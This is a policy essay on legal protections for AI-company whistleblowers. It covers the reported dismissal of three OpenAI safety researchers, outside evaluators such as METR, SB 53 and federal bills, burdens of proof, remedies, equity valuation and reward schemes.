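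The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, replied on October 8 in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny acting outside the mandates of their jobs or being the source of a news story about a new model design that would be harder to monitor. Their situations differ a good deal.

Korbak was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing its rules for the investigation while he was trying to follow them.

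Balesni also worked on that investigation, but the letter defends his outside contacts on a different project. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping the ability to monitor their models' reasoning. He says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", and denies sharing the company's intellectual property. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, kept his managers informed, and coordinated the work with executives and board members.

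Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email, a reason that did not involve an evaluator. She says the company had given her access for recruiting and that its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. The letter says she accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

A later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), describes a suspected leak of model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to another, Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026), OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, a safety organisation that had examined the Hugging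 Face breach alongside METR. The setting doesn't show what the messages contained, because people use it as a routine precaution as well as to hide misconduct.

OpenAI has not publicly identified the information, the rules or which researcher broke which rule. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may or may not mean the model designs in the later reports. It is also unclear whether the recipients already had permission to see the information. If they did, the researchers may have broken only a procedural rule. If someone sent the recipients an unreleased model design unrelated to their investigation, OpenAI would have a much better case.

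### The letter from House Democrats

On October 29, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar of Texas wrote to Sam Altman. They described the three dismissed researchers as "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information. Constantin reports that they also sent 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups.

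The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. The employees raised their concern inside the company, with a recipient that SB 53 covers, but to be protected they would still have needed to show a qualifying danger or violation.

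The letter was not a subpoena, so OpenAI had no legal duty to answer it. None of the three researchers appears to have sued the company.

### Would a disclosure to METR qualify?

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, declined to judge the dismissals without knowing what the researchers had shared. But he said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside AI safety organisations, and he thought there probably shouldn't be one. The statutes support his reading of current law.

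SB 53 does not name METR as a recipient of reports, and an employee would have only a weak argument that METR counts as part of the company while investigating at the company's request. Under the law, an internal recipient must be either someone with authority over the employee or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. METR's staff could investigate the Hugging Face breach, but they had no authority over OpenAI's employees and were not employees themselves.

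Section 1102.5 has a similar list of internal recipients, and METR is not a public body. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and the matching amendment to the defence bill don't name evaluators either, but they protect reports to colleagues with the authority to deal with a problem. An employee could argue that an invited investigator counts as a colleague. A court that followed *Tides v. Boeing*, in which two auditors lost after talking to a newspaper, would probably reject that argument.

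The amendment that AIWI and CARMA propose would protect some disclosures to the public. If Congress adopts it, the final text should make clear that it also covers private disclosures to smaller audiences. Otherwise an employee who met its conditions might be protected for telling a newspaper but not for sending a confidential message to METR.

The EU Whistleblower Directive leaves the same gap, because a private message to an evaluator doesn't make anything public. But the directive lets an outside company run an employer's internal reporting channel. If a developer appointed METR to do this, an employee in Paris who used the channel to report a breach of the AI Act would be reporting internally. A report to METR in its ordinary role as an evaluator would not count as internal.

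British law deals with this better. If an employer authorises a procedure for reporting to an outsider, the Employment Rights Act treats a worker who follows it as having told the employer. Without such a procedure, a tribunal could still ask whether it was reasonable to tell an evaluator.

Reporting to a protected recipient would not be enough if the subject of the report didn't qualify. The three researchers probably count as covered employees under SB 53, since their work included safety cases, alignment evaluations and monitoring models. In their letter, they warn that models are becoming harder to monitor. To rely on SB 53's catastrophic-risk test, one of them would have had to connect that general trend to a specific and substantial danger.

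### When talking to evaluators is part of the job

Section 1102.5 protects a qualifying report even if making such reports is part of the employee's job. An employer can't defeat a claim by arguing that a safety researcher was only doing her job when she told the Attorney General about a violation. But this rule doesn't add METR to the recipients the section covers. Under at-will employment, OpenAI could have dismissed Korbak even if he had followed every instruction about METR, unless another law prohibited its reason for dismissing him.

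Authorisation would help him more if OpenAI sued him. A company can hardly claim that an employee stole a trade secret or breached confidentiality by giving an evaluator what it had told him to give. He and OpenAI might still disagree about what that included.

Section 1102.5 also protects employees who refuse to take part in a violation of law. For example, giving METR a false account of a catastrophic risk could violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so an employee whose manager told her to do this could refuse and report the instruction to the Attorney General. California law therefore protects her better for refusing to mislead METR than for volunteering the truth to it.

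Sending the same evidence to an official would not protect what an employee told METR, just as it would not protect what she told a newspaper. However, Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer from punishing someone because it believes she has told the government about a violation or may do so. If a company dismissed an employee because it feared that her conversations with METR would lead to a report to the Attorney General, she might have a claim even though she had told only METR. Korbak and colleagues mention no report to a government official in their letter.

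This argument would not fit Wang's account, because she says the stated reason was an email she opened. She would need to show that OpenAI used the email as a pretext to punish her for something the law protects, such as reporting a violation internally.

### What the new access agreements change

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) described third-party assessments as tests of models that confirm or add to the evidence for safety claims. By late 2026, developers were letting evaluators examine the company as well as the model. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days inside the company, which critics said was too short. On September 12, Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators.

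Anthropic had made the same commitment, and it announced the first results on October 15. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. The company says it can't publish all of its safety evidence because some would help attackers and some is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see that evidence and publish their conclusions.

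Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but it did not.

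| | METR at OpenAI, June 2026 | METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | Four assessors at OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Model, raw reasoning and written answers | Office, company equipment and internal tools | Within an agreed scope |
| Publication | OpenAI had to approve | No veto for Anthropic | Independent, but OpenAI can request a delay |
| Redaction | Part of OpenAI's approval | Anthropic can require some | OpenAI can remove confidential information |

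The right to publish is an improvement on the June arrangement. Evaluators have also found ways to be open about what they leave out. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read a version of an Anthropic risk report that included five passages the public couldn't see. It tried to indicate wherever its conclusions relied on non-public evidence.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges is right that the comparison is weak, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. But an evaluator without formal power can still publish a damaging report, and a company that expelled the evaluator just before publication would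 attract a lot of attention.

Gyges also quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An insider may reasonably worry that what she tells an evaluator in confidence will get back to her manager.

The reported terms cover what evaluators may see and publish, but include no protection for an employee who tells an evaluator too much. Even if the contract between METR and a developer included such protection, she generally couldn't enforce it unless the parties had meant to give her that right. Closer access may increase her risk, because an employee who once answered written questions through a single contact may now share an office with evaluators, where an unplanned conversation can easily go beyond the agreed scope.

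Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has said it agrees with their recommendations. Clear rules would be useful even if OpenAI was right to dismiss all three employees, because a rule does little to protect secrets if people can't tell what it is.

### Outside auditors under the White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which included a commitment to partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord's four commitments "morally binding". In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Scorah (2026) point out that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers two days after its president signed the accord. All three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral, and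 they treat the reported link to evaluators as more certain than the evidence allows. But they are right that a company can choose what its evaluators learn under a voluntary system.

The government has since set deadlines. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and that minimum standards for internal controls were due a month later.

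None of this makes an auditor a protected recipient. An employee also couldn't rely on section 1102.5 if she reported only that her company had broken the Accord, because a voluntary commitment is not a law. She might have a claim if the company had lied to customers about having an independent auditor, since that could break consumer protection law. The new standards would be a convenient place to require companies to let staff speak freely to auditors, but a voluntary standard would still give an employee no statutory claim if she were fired for doing so.

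### Making evaluators protected recipients

Legislators could add accredited evaluators to the list in SB 53 or the federal bill. Britain has set a partial precedent by including the NSPCC, a children's charity, on its official list of bodies that can receive whistleblowers' reports. A public body could accredit evaluators that have the necessary expertise, hold no shares in the developers they examine, and can receive confidential reports securely.

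The security objection is serious because every new recipient is another target for spies and hackers, and a small nonprofit may be easier to break into than a developer. A dishonest employee could also send a valuable model design to a friend at an accredited evaluator and call it a safety report. Developers already worry about evaluators' security. Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* describes how Anthropic imposed security requirements on outside testers.

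The risk is much smaller if the law covers only disclosures to evaluators the developer has already let in. Suppose 60 employees know about the tester's pathogen result. If she tells six evaluators who work in the same building on company computers, the number of people who know rises by 10%, and no document leaves the company's systems. The law could also exclude model weights and any technical detail the evaluators don't need to understand the danger.

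This would still leave the evaluator dependent on the developer's permission. METR might hesitate to act on a report if it could lose its access as a result. The statute should therefore forbid a developer from ending an evaluation because the evaluator received a protected report.

### A safe harbour in the employment contract

A developer could act sooner by promising its staff in writing that it will not punish them for what they tell a named evaluator in good faith. The promise would need to cover honest mistakes about the scope of the evaluation, since cautious employees fear making them. The developer could also name someone who must tell employees within two days whether they may share a particular document.

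Such a clause would probably have helped Korbak the most, if his account is accurate, because his contact with METR was part of an authorised investigation. It would have helped Balesni only if it also covered his work with other companies. It would not have helped Wang, whose stated offence did not involve an evaluator.

The security objection is that a broad promise would weaken the company's ability to investigate leaks. An employee caught sending secrets could say she thought the evaluator needed them. The company could address this by limiting the safe harbour to messages sent through an approved system that keeps records. But if managers could read those records freely, staff would stop using the system. The evaluator could hold the records instead, and release them only when an independent reviewer found good evidence of misuse.

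The main weakness of the safe harbour is that the company writes the promise and can usually change it for the future. A legislature could fix this by requiring companies to offer the safe harbour and treating a dismissal that breaches it as unlawful retaliation.

### Sending the information through a regulator

Under this option, the employee reports to the Attorney General, whose office hires an evaluator to examine the evidence. SB 53 already protects covered employees who make qualifying reports to the Attorney General. The state would get the expertise it lacks, and the evaluator would work for the public. The office would have to avoid hiring evaluators who are paid by the developer or depend on it for access.

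SB 53 doesn't mention sending employees' reports to private evaluators, so legislators should explicitly authorise it. Sharing a report would put any secrets in it in at least two more places, and a state office may not be well equipped to protect them. Officials could reduce that risk by having the evaluator examine sensitive material on the developer's premises. Delay would be harder to avoid, and if a release were ten days away, the office would need an evaluator already under contract.

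AI evaluators could also have a duty to pass credible warnings of severe danger to the regulator. US securities law puts a similar duty on auditors of listed companies. If they tell the board about a serious illegal act that managers have failed to remedy, and the board doesn't notify the SEC within one business day, the auditors must do so themselves.

With that duty in place, legislators could borrow the words in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that protect an employee who causes information to reach an official. The Boeing auditors relied on those words and lost, because officials might only have read about their complaint in a newspaper. An AI employee would have a much better argument if the evaluator she told had a legal duty to pass her warning on. She could then speak to someone who understood the test, and her protection would not depend on guessing which government office to write to.

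## Proof, remedies and rewards

A worker who takes a qualifying concern to a protected recipient can still lose her job. She then has to prove that her report was part of the reason, and she may wait years for a payment that covers only some of what she lost.

### What the employee has to prove

Suppose the biosecurity tester reports her pathogen result to California's Attorney General on January 5, and her company dismisses her in March. To win a retaliation case, she has to prove four things:

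1. She made a protected disclosure.
2. Someone who influenced the decision knew or suspected that she had made it.
3. The company acted against her, for example by dismissing her or cancelling her equity.
4. Her report contributed to that action.

The second point is difficult for someone who reported anonymously, because her managers may be able to say truthfully that they didn't know she was the source. If they guessed, she needs evidence that they did, such as a record of them searching the access logs for the document she sent.

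SB 53 sets the standard of proof for the fourth point. In the text published by FindLaw, the employee must show "by a preponderance of the evidence" that her report was a "contributing factor", meaning that it more likely than not played some part. The developer can still win, but only with "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons". The California Supreme Court confirmed in *Lawson v. PPG* (2022) that the same kind of test applies to reports of legal violations under section 1102.5, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025).

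These burdens matter most when a company has more than one reason to fire someone. Suppose the tester also missed an important deadline. Under an ordinary causation test, she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had stayed quiet. Under the contributing-factor test, the company has to prove that it would have fired her for the missed deadline alone, so she wins if the evidence on that question is evenly balanced.

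The word "independent" should also help her when the supposed misconduct is the report itself. If the law protected her for sending a confidential document to the Attorney General, the company could hardly defend dismissing her for sending it. It would have a much better defence if she had sent the document to a recipient the law doesn't cover.

### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities for the bank UBS. Federal rules required his reports to be independent, and he told his supervisor that two people on the trading desk were pressing him to support their business strategies. UBS dismissed him in 2012, about a month after his second complaint. He sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and a jury awarded him $903,300. According to Miller Nash's *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One*, $653,300 of that was back pay.

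UBS appealed, arguing that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that argument in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). A whistleblower must show that the report contributed to the dismissal, but not that anyone acted out of animosity. A manager might like an employee and still remove him because the traders he reported no longer want to work with him. UBS warned that innocent employers would lose cases under this rule. The Court answered that an employer can protect itself by proving it would have treated an otherwise identical employee who had not made a report the same way.

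The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, overturned Murray's victory a year later in *Murray v. UBS Sec., LLC* (2025). The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor was anything that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to dismiss him. The appeals court held that this definition was too loose, because the report must actually have helped cause the dismissal. It gave the example of a company that consults lawyers before dismissing a whistleblower. The report has affected how the dismissal happens, but it may have played no part in the decision. One of the three judges dissented.

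Murray asked the Supreme Court to step in again. His *Murray v. UBS Securities Petition* (2025) argues that eight other federal appeals courts use the looser definition. The Second Circuit had answered that those courts weren't deciding how to instruct a jury. The justices declined the case in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). More than 13 years after losing his job, Murray had no award and faced a second trial. UBS maintains that it dismissed him as part of cost cuts that eliminated thousands of jobs.

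The dispute would also affect AI workers under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, because the bill takes its burdens of proof from the same federal statute. A worker in New York would face the Second Circuit's stricter definition, while one in San Francisco would probably benefit from the looser one, which the Ninth Circuit and other courts have used. Congress could avoid this by defining the term in the bill. It could also copy the Whistleblower Protection Act, which lets a federal employee prove the connection by showing that the official knew of her disclosure and acted within a reasonable time.

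The U.S. Senate text of the bill applies the borrowed burdens of proof to complaints filed with the Labor Department. Its provisions on court cases provide for a jury trial but don't mention burdens of proof, so an employer could argue in court for the ordinary test, which is harder for the whistleblower to meet. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the easier test in court, and adding one sentence to the bill would do the same.

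Timing can also help an employee prove retaliation. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Laws that Prohibit Retaliation and Discrimination* describes a presumption of retaliation when an employer acts against an employee within 90 days of certain protected activity, which the employer can rebut. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to adopt the same rule. The tester's dismissal in March would fall within the 90 days, but an employer could avoid the presumption by waiting longer. SB 53's whistleblower section contains no such presumption, so the presumption may not help someone who reported a catastrophic risk that broke no law.

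### The safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026

Ryan Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy, and her team wrote the rules for how people could use its products. Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that she had told colleagues she opposed plans to allow sexually explicit conversations. She also thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, after a leave of absence.

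OpenAI told her she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, an allegation she calls "absolutely false". The company praised her contributions and said her departure "was not related to any issue she raised", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern that began with Daniel Kokotajlo, but concede that almost nobody could prove it was retaliation. The timing invites suspicion, but a company also has a duty to act on a credible discrimination complaint, and raising a safety concern doesn't make an executive immune from one. OpenAI holds most of the evidence that would settle the matter: when the colleague complained, whether the people who investigated knew about her objections, and what the company did to other executives accused of similar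 conduct.

Both explanations could also be partly true. If managers took the complaint seriously but would have only warned an executive who had raised no objections, her objections contributed to the dismissal and OpenAI should lose. If they would have dismissed anyone for the same conduct, the company should win, even if they were pleased to see her go.

She might never reach that question. Opposing a lawful product is not the same as reporting a violation, and adult conversations are very different from the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers. Her best claim would rest on the warning about child exploitation material, if she reasonably believed the company was breaking the law.

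A court may have to resolve a similar conflict at xAI. In June 2026 a former engineer sued the company in California, alleging that it fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about safety and bias in its chatbot Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### What a successful claimant receives

| | California | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|
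| Where she starts | Court or the state Labor Commissioner | Labor Department, then court if it makes no final decision within 180 days |
| Lost pay | Damages for her losses | Double back pay with interest, plus other damages |
| Return to work | A court can order it | Yes, with the same seniority |
| Legal fees | Yes, if she wins | Yes, if she wins |
| Penalty on the employer | Up to $10,000, paid to her | None |
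| Forced arbitration | No rule in SB 53 | An employer can't require it before she seeks relief |

Many companies' employment contracts require workers to take disputes to arbitration, which is a private hearing. The federal rule against this requirement would help the public as well as the worker, because evidence usually becomes public in a trial but not in arbitration.

California's $10,000 penalty for retaliation is only 0.002% of a year's revenue for a frontier developer that takes in $500 million, and less for a larger one. The same company could owe up to $1 million for misleading the public about a catastrophic risk, far more than for dismissing the employee who exposed the deception. LawAI calls the penalty "meagre", though it adds that a lawsuit for damages could still deter a company. The penalty also may not apply when a worker reports a danger that breaks no law. The wording in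 the California Legislature's *2024 California Code* (2024) covers violations of "this section", meaning section 1102.5, and SB 53 protects those reports in a different section.

Whistleblowers are less certain to recover their legal fees than the table suggests. Greenberg Traurig's *Court of Appeals Decision May Offer Employers Relief for Attorneys' Fees* (2025) describes a case in which a trial court awarded $400,000 in fees to Lampkin, a county employee. The jury had found that whistleblowing contributed to the county's actions, but also that the county would have taken them anyway. The appeal court cancelled the award. A worker can therefore prove that whistleblowing contributed to an employer's actions against her and still have to pay her own lawyers. In Murray's case, legal fees came to $1.77 million, nearly twice what the jury awarded him.

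The federal bill gives whistleblowers up to six years to sue, but only if they have already complained to the Labor Department. The procedure it borrows for those complaints has a 90-day deadline, so an engineer who spends four months looking for a lawyer could lose both options. Sarbanes-Oxley had the same 90-day limit until Congress doubled it in 2010.

### An engineer with $2 million in equity

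How much these remedies are worth depends largely on how a court treats equity. Take an engineer who earns $500,000 a year in cash, has $2 million in unvested equity, and spends 18 months out of work after her employer retaliates. The calculation assumes that:

- all the equity would have vested evenly over those 18 months;
- she earns nothing in the meantime, then finds a job with the same salary but never replaces the lost equity;
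- if she wins, she recovers everything the law allows and her legal fees, and if she loses, she owes nothing;
- taxes, interest, distress and changes in the share price don't matter.

She loses $750,000 in salary and $2 million in equity, for a total of $2.75 million. Dividing that loss by what she would recover if she won gives the chance of winning she needs to break even on average.

| Law and treatment of equity | Recovery if she wins | Share of her loss | Break-even chance of winning |
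|---|---|---|---|
| California, equity excluded | $760,000 | 28% | None |
| California, equity included | $2.76 million | 100% | 99.6% |
| Federal bill, equity excluded | $1.5 million | 55% | None |
| Federal bill, equity as ordinary damages | $3.5 million | 127% | 79% |
| Federal bill, equity doubled as back pay | $5.5 million | 200% | 50% |

"None" means she would be worse off even if she were certain to win. The California figures include the full $10,000 penalty, which is the only reason her break-even chance falls below 100% when equity counts. These percentages don't depend on how likely the company is to retaliate, because without retaliation she has neither a loss nor a claim.

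It is unclear which row would apply. Gitau and colleagues think a court would probably count lost equity under the federal bill, but they call the case law thin and contested. Courts have treated such losses as speculative, and in *Shah v. Skillz* a California court held that stock options are not wages. An employer could cite that decision to argue that equity isn't "back pay" and shouldn't be doubled. The two federal rows that include equity differ by $2 million. Gitau and colleagues would remove the ambiguity by adding equity to the bill's definition of back pay.

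The engineer in this example has more equity at stake than most. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic's engineers, with 44% to 57% of it in equity. At those rates, an engineer would lose roughly $370,000 to $480,000 in equity over 18 months. The $2 million figure better fits a senior employee, or one who joined early and saw the shares rise.

A statute should also specify the date for valuing a dismissed whistleblower's shares. If the company's value triples between the dismissal and the trial, $2 million of equity becomes $6 million, and the parties will dispute which figure applies. A judge could avoid this dispute by ordering the company to hand over the shares instead of their cash value.

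### How often workers win

The break-even figures look worse when compared with how rarely employees have won at the Labor Department, which would handle complaints under the federal bill. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of Sarbanes-Oxley complaints in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Of the 361 cases that the department's investigators decided, employees won 13, or 3.6%. They won 6.5% of the cases that went on to the department's judges.

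If the engineer had a 3.6% chance of winning, her expected award under the most generous reading of the federal bill would be about $198,000, compared with a loss of $2.75 million. Her real prospects are probably better, because Moberly's figures exclude settlements, which end many strong cases, and predate both the law's extension to subsidiaries and the Supreme Court's ruling for Murray. Still, Moberly found that employees often lost on legal technicalities, such as missing the deadline, before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. Doubling the damages without addressing those technicalities may therefore change very little.

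### Relief before the trial

The cheapest way to reduce the engineer's loss is to restore her pay and vesting early. If a judge did so after two months, she would lose about $306,000 instead of $2.75 million and could afford to wait for a trial.

California's SB 53 already lets a covered employee ask a court for temporary relief. Under the state's general rule in the California Legislature's *2023 California Code* (2023), a judge must grant it if "reasonable cause exists to believe a violation has occurred". The order can last until the final decision, but the employer may still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct, such as theft.

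Employers dislike the low standard. Goodwin's *California Retaliation Law Altered to Favor Employees* (2017) warned that a company could have to take back an employee and work with her for many months while the case continued. The objection is stronger at a frontier developer, which might have to give someone it accuses of leaking secrets access to its model weights. But the judge could keep her on paid leave while her equity continues to vest, which would protect her income without giving her access to the company's systems. The statute should also specify whether she has to repay the money if she eventually loses, since the fear of a large bill could stop her from asking for relief.

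Gitau and colleagues want to add early relief to the federal bill by copying a California provision under which a state official asks the court for that relief. SB 53 is a better model because employees can ask the court themselves, without waiting for a busy agency to act.

They also seem to overlook that the procedure the bill borrows already requires the Labor Department to order reinstatement as soon as it finds reasonable cause, and that an employer's objection doesn't suspend the order. But courts may not enforce these orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), the Second Circuit refused to uphold an injunction enforcing one under Sarbanes-Oxley. Congress could say explicitly that courts must enforce them.

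Early relief is most urgent for foreign workers. An H-1B visa ties an engineer's right to stay in the United States to her employer. If she loses her job, she generally has at most 60 days to find a new sponsor or another basis for staying. If she wins her case three years later, she may already have left the country. Gitau and colleagues propose giving workers in this position permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the case continues, once they make a credible showing of retaliation.

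### Fines large enough to notice

Damages compensate the worker but may not deter a rich company. Gitau and colleagues contrast a $600,000 payout with the $6 billion a year that a company might spend on stock compensation. They propose a fine of up to 1% of worldwide annual revenue for each act of retaliation, or up to $50 million for a company with $5 billion in revenue.

A fine of that size would get a board's attention. It would also give companies a reason to fight every case to the end, since settling might look like an admission. Officials may hesitate to impose it over one disputed dismissal. Reserving the top of the range for repeated or deliberate retaliation would make the fine more credible. The proposal also includes prison terms of up to a year for deliberate retaliation, and up to five years if the victim had reported a serious danger. Prosecutors would have to prove retaliatory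 intent, which Murray did not have to do, so convictions would be rare. Gitau and colleagues expect the prison terms to work mainly as a deterrent.

### Do rewards bring people forward?

At best, these remedies aim to put the worker back where she started. Some laws also offer her a reward. The SEC gives whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to a case with penalties of more than $1 million. According to its annual report, it awarded $255 million to 47 people in the 2024 fiscal year, an average of about $5.4 million each. Half of an average award could cover the engineer's whole loss, whether or not she won a retaliation case.

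The best-known evidence on rewards comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had dismissed them, pushed them out or changed their duties significantly.

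The economists then compared healthcare with other industries. Healthcare fraud is often committed against the government, and the False Claims Act lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. Money is a plausible explanation for much of the difference, but healthcare differs in many other ways. For example, fraudulent bills may be easier for ordinary staff to spot.

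### Why a share of the fine suits AI badly

If rewards are paid out of fines, a whistleblower is paid only when the company is fined. If the biosecurity tester warns that a lawful model could help someone make a pathogen, and the company fixes it, there is no fine and she receives nothing, even though warnings that prevent harm are the most useful kind. An employee who wanted the money would do better to wait until the company had broken the law, and better still to wait until it had committed more violations.

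Even where a developer has broken the law, awards would be small. At the SEC's top rate of 30%, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would give a whistleblower at most $300,000, about 11% of the engineer's loss. For an award to cover the full loss, the state would have to collect almost $9.2 million, or at least ten maximum penalties.

Legislators could instead create a public fund for rewards, perhaps financed by a levy on large developers. A panel with technical expertise could pay for reports that revealed important evidence the state didn't have, especially if an independent test confirmed it or the company changed its safeguards as a result. The payment wouldn't depend on a violation or on anyone getting hurt. But the panel would have to judge how serious a danger was even when the feared event never happened, and a generous fund would tempt people to exaggerate.

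Critics say that rewards attract weak reports, and the SEC's experience partly supports this. It received 24,980 tips in the 2024 fiscal year, more than 500 for every person it paid. But two people sent more than 14,000 of those tips, which a simple filter could handle. Awards also take years to arrive, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the quality of tips.

Research on the False Claims Act is more reassuring. Dyck and his colleagues found no evidence that stronger rewards led to more frivolous suits. In *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that larger expected rewards brought more lawsuits, and that the share the government joined and the share that settled both rose. If the extra cases had been mostly meritless, those shares should have fallen.

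That evidence may not carry over to warnings about AI. A false claim leaves invoices that a court can check, and a whistleblower usually has to persuade a lawyer to take the case before the government hears about it. A tip about a future danger has not been screened in this way. However, so few people have inside knowledge of frontier models that a state office with a handful of specialists could probably read everything they sent.

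For now, a more modest fund might do more good. The AI Whistleblower Initiative already offers defence grants to AI insiders. A public version could pay an employee's legal bills and living costs from the day she shows reasonable cause to think her employer retaliated. That would reduce what she risks by reporting and give her little reason to invent a danger, because she would receive nothing unless the company had punished her.
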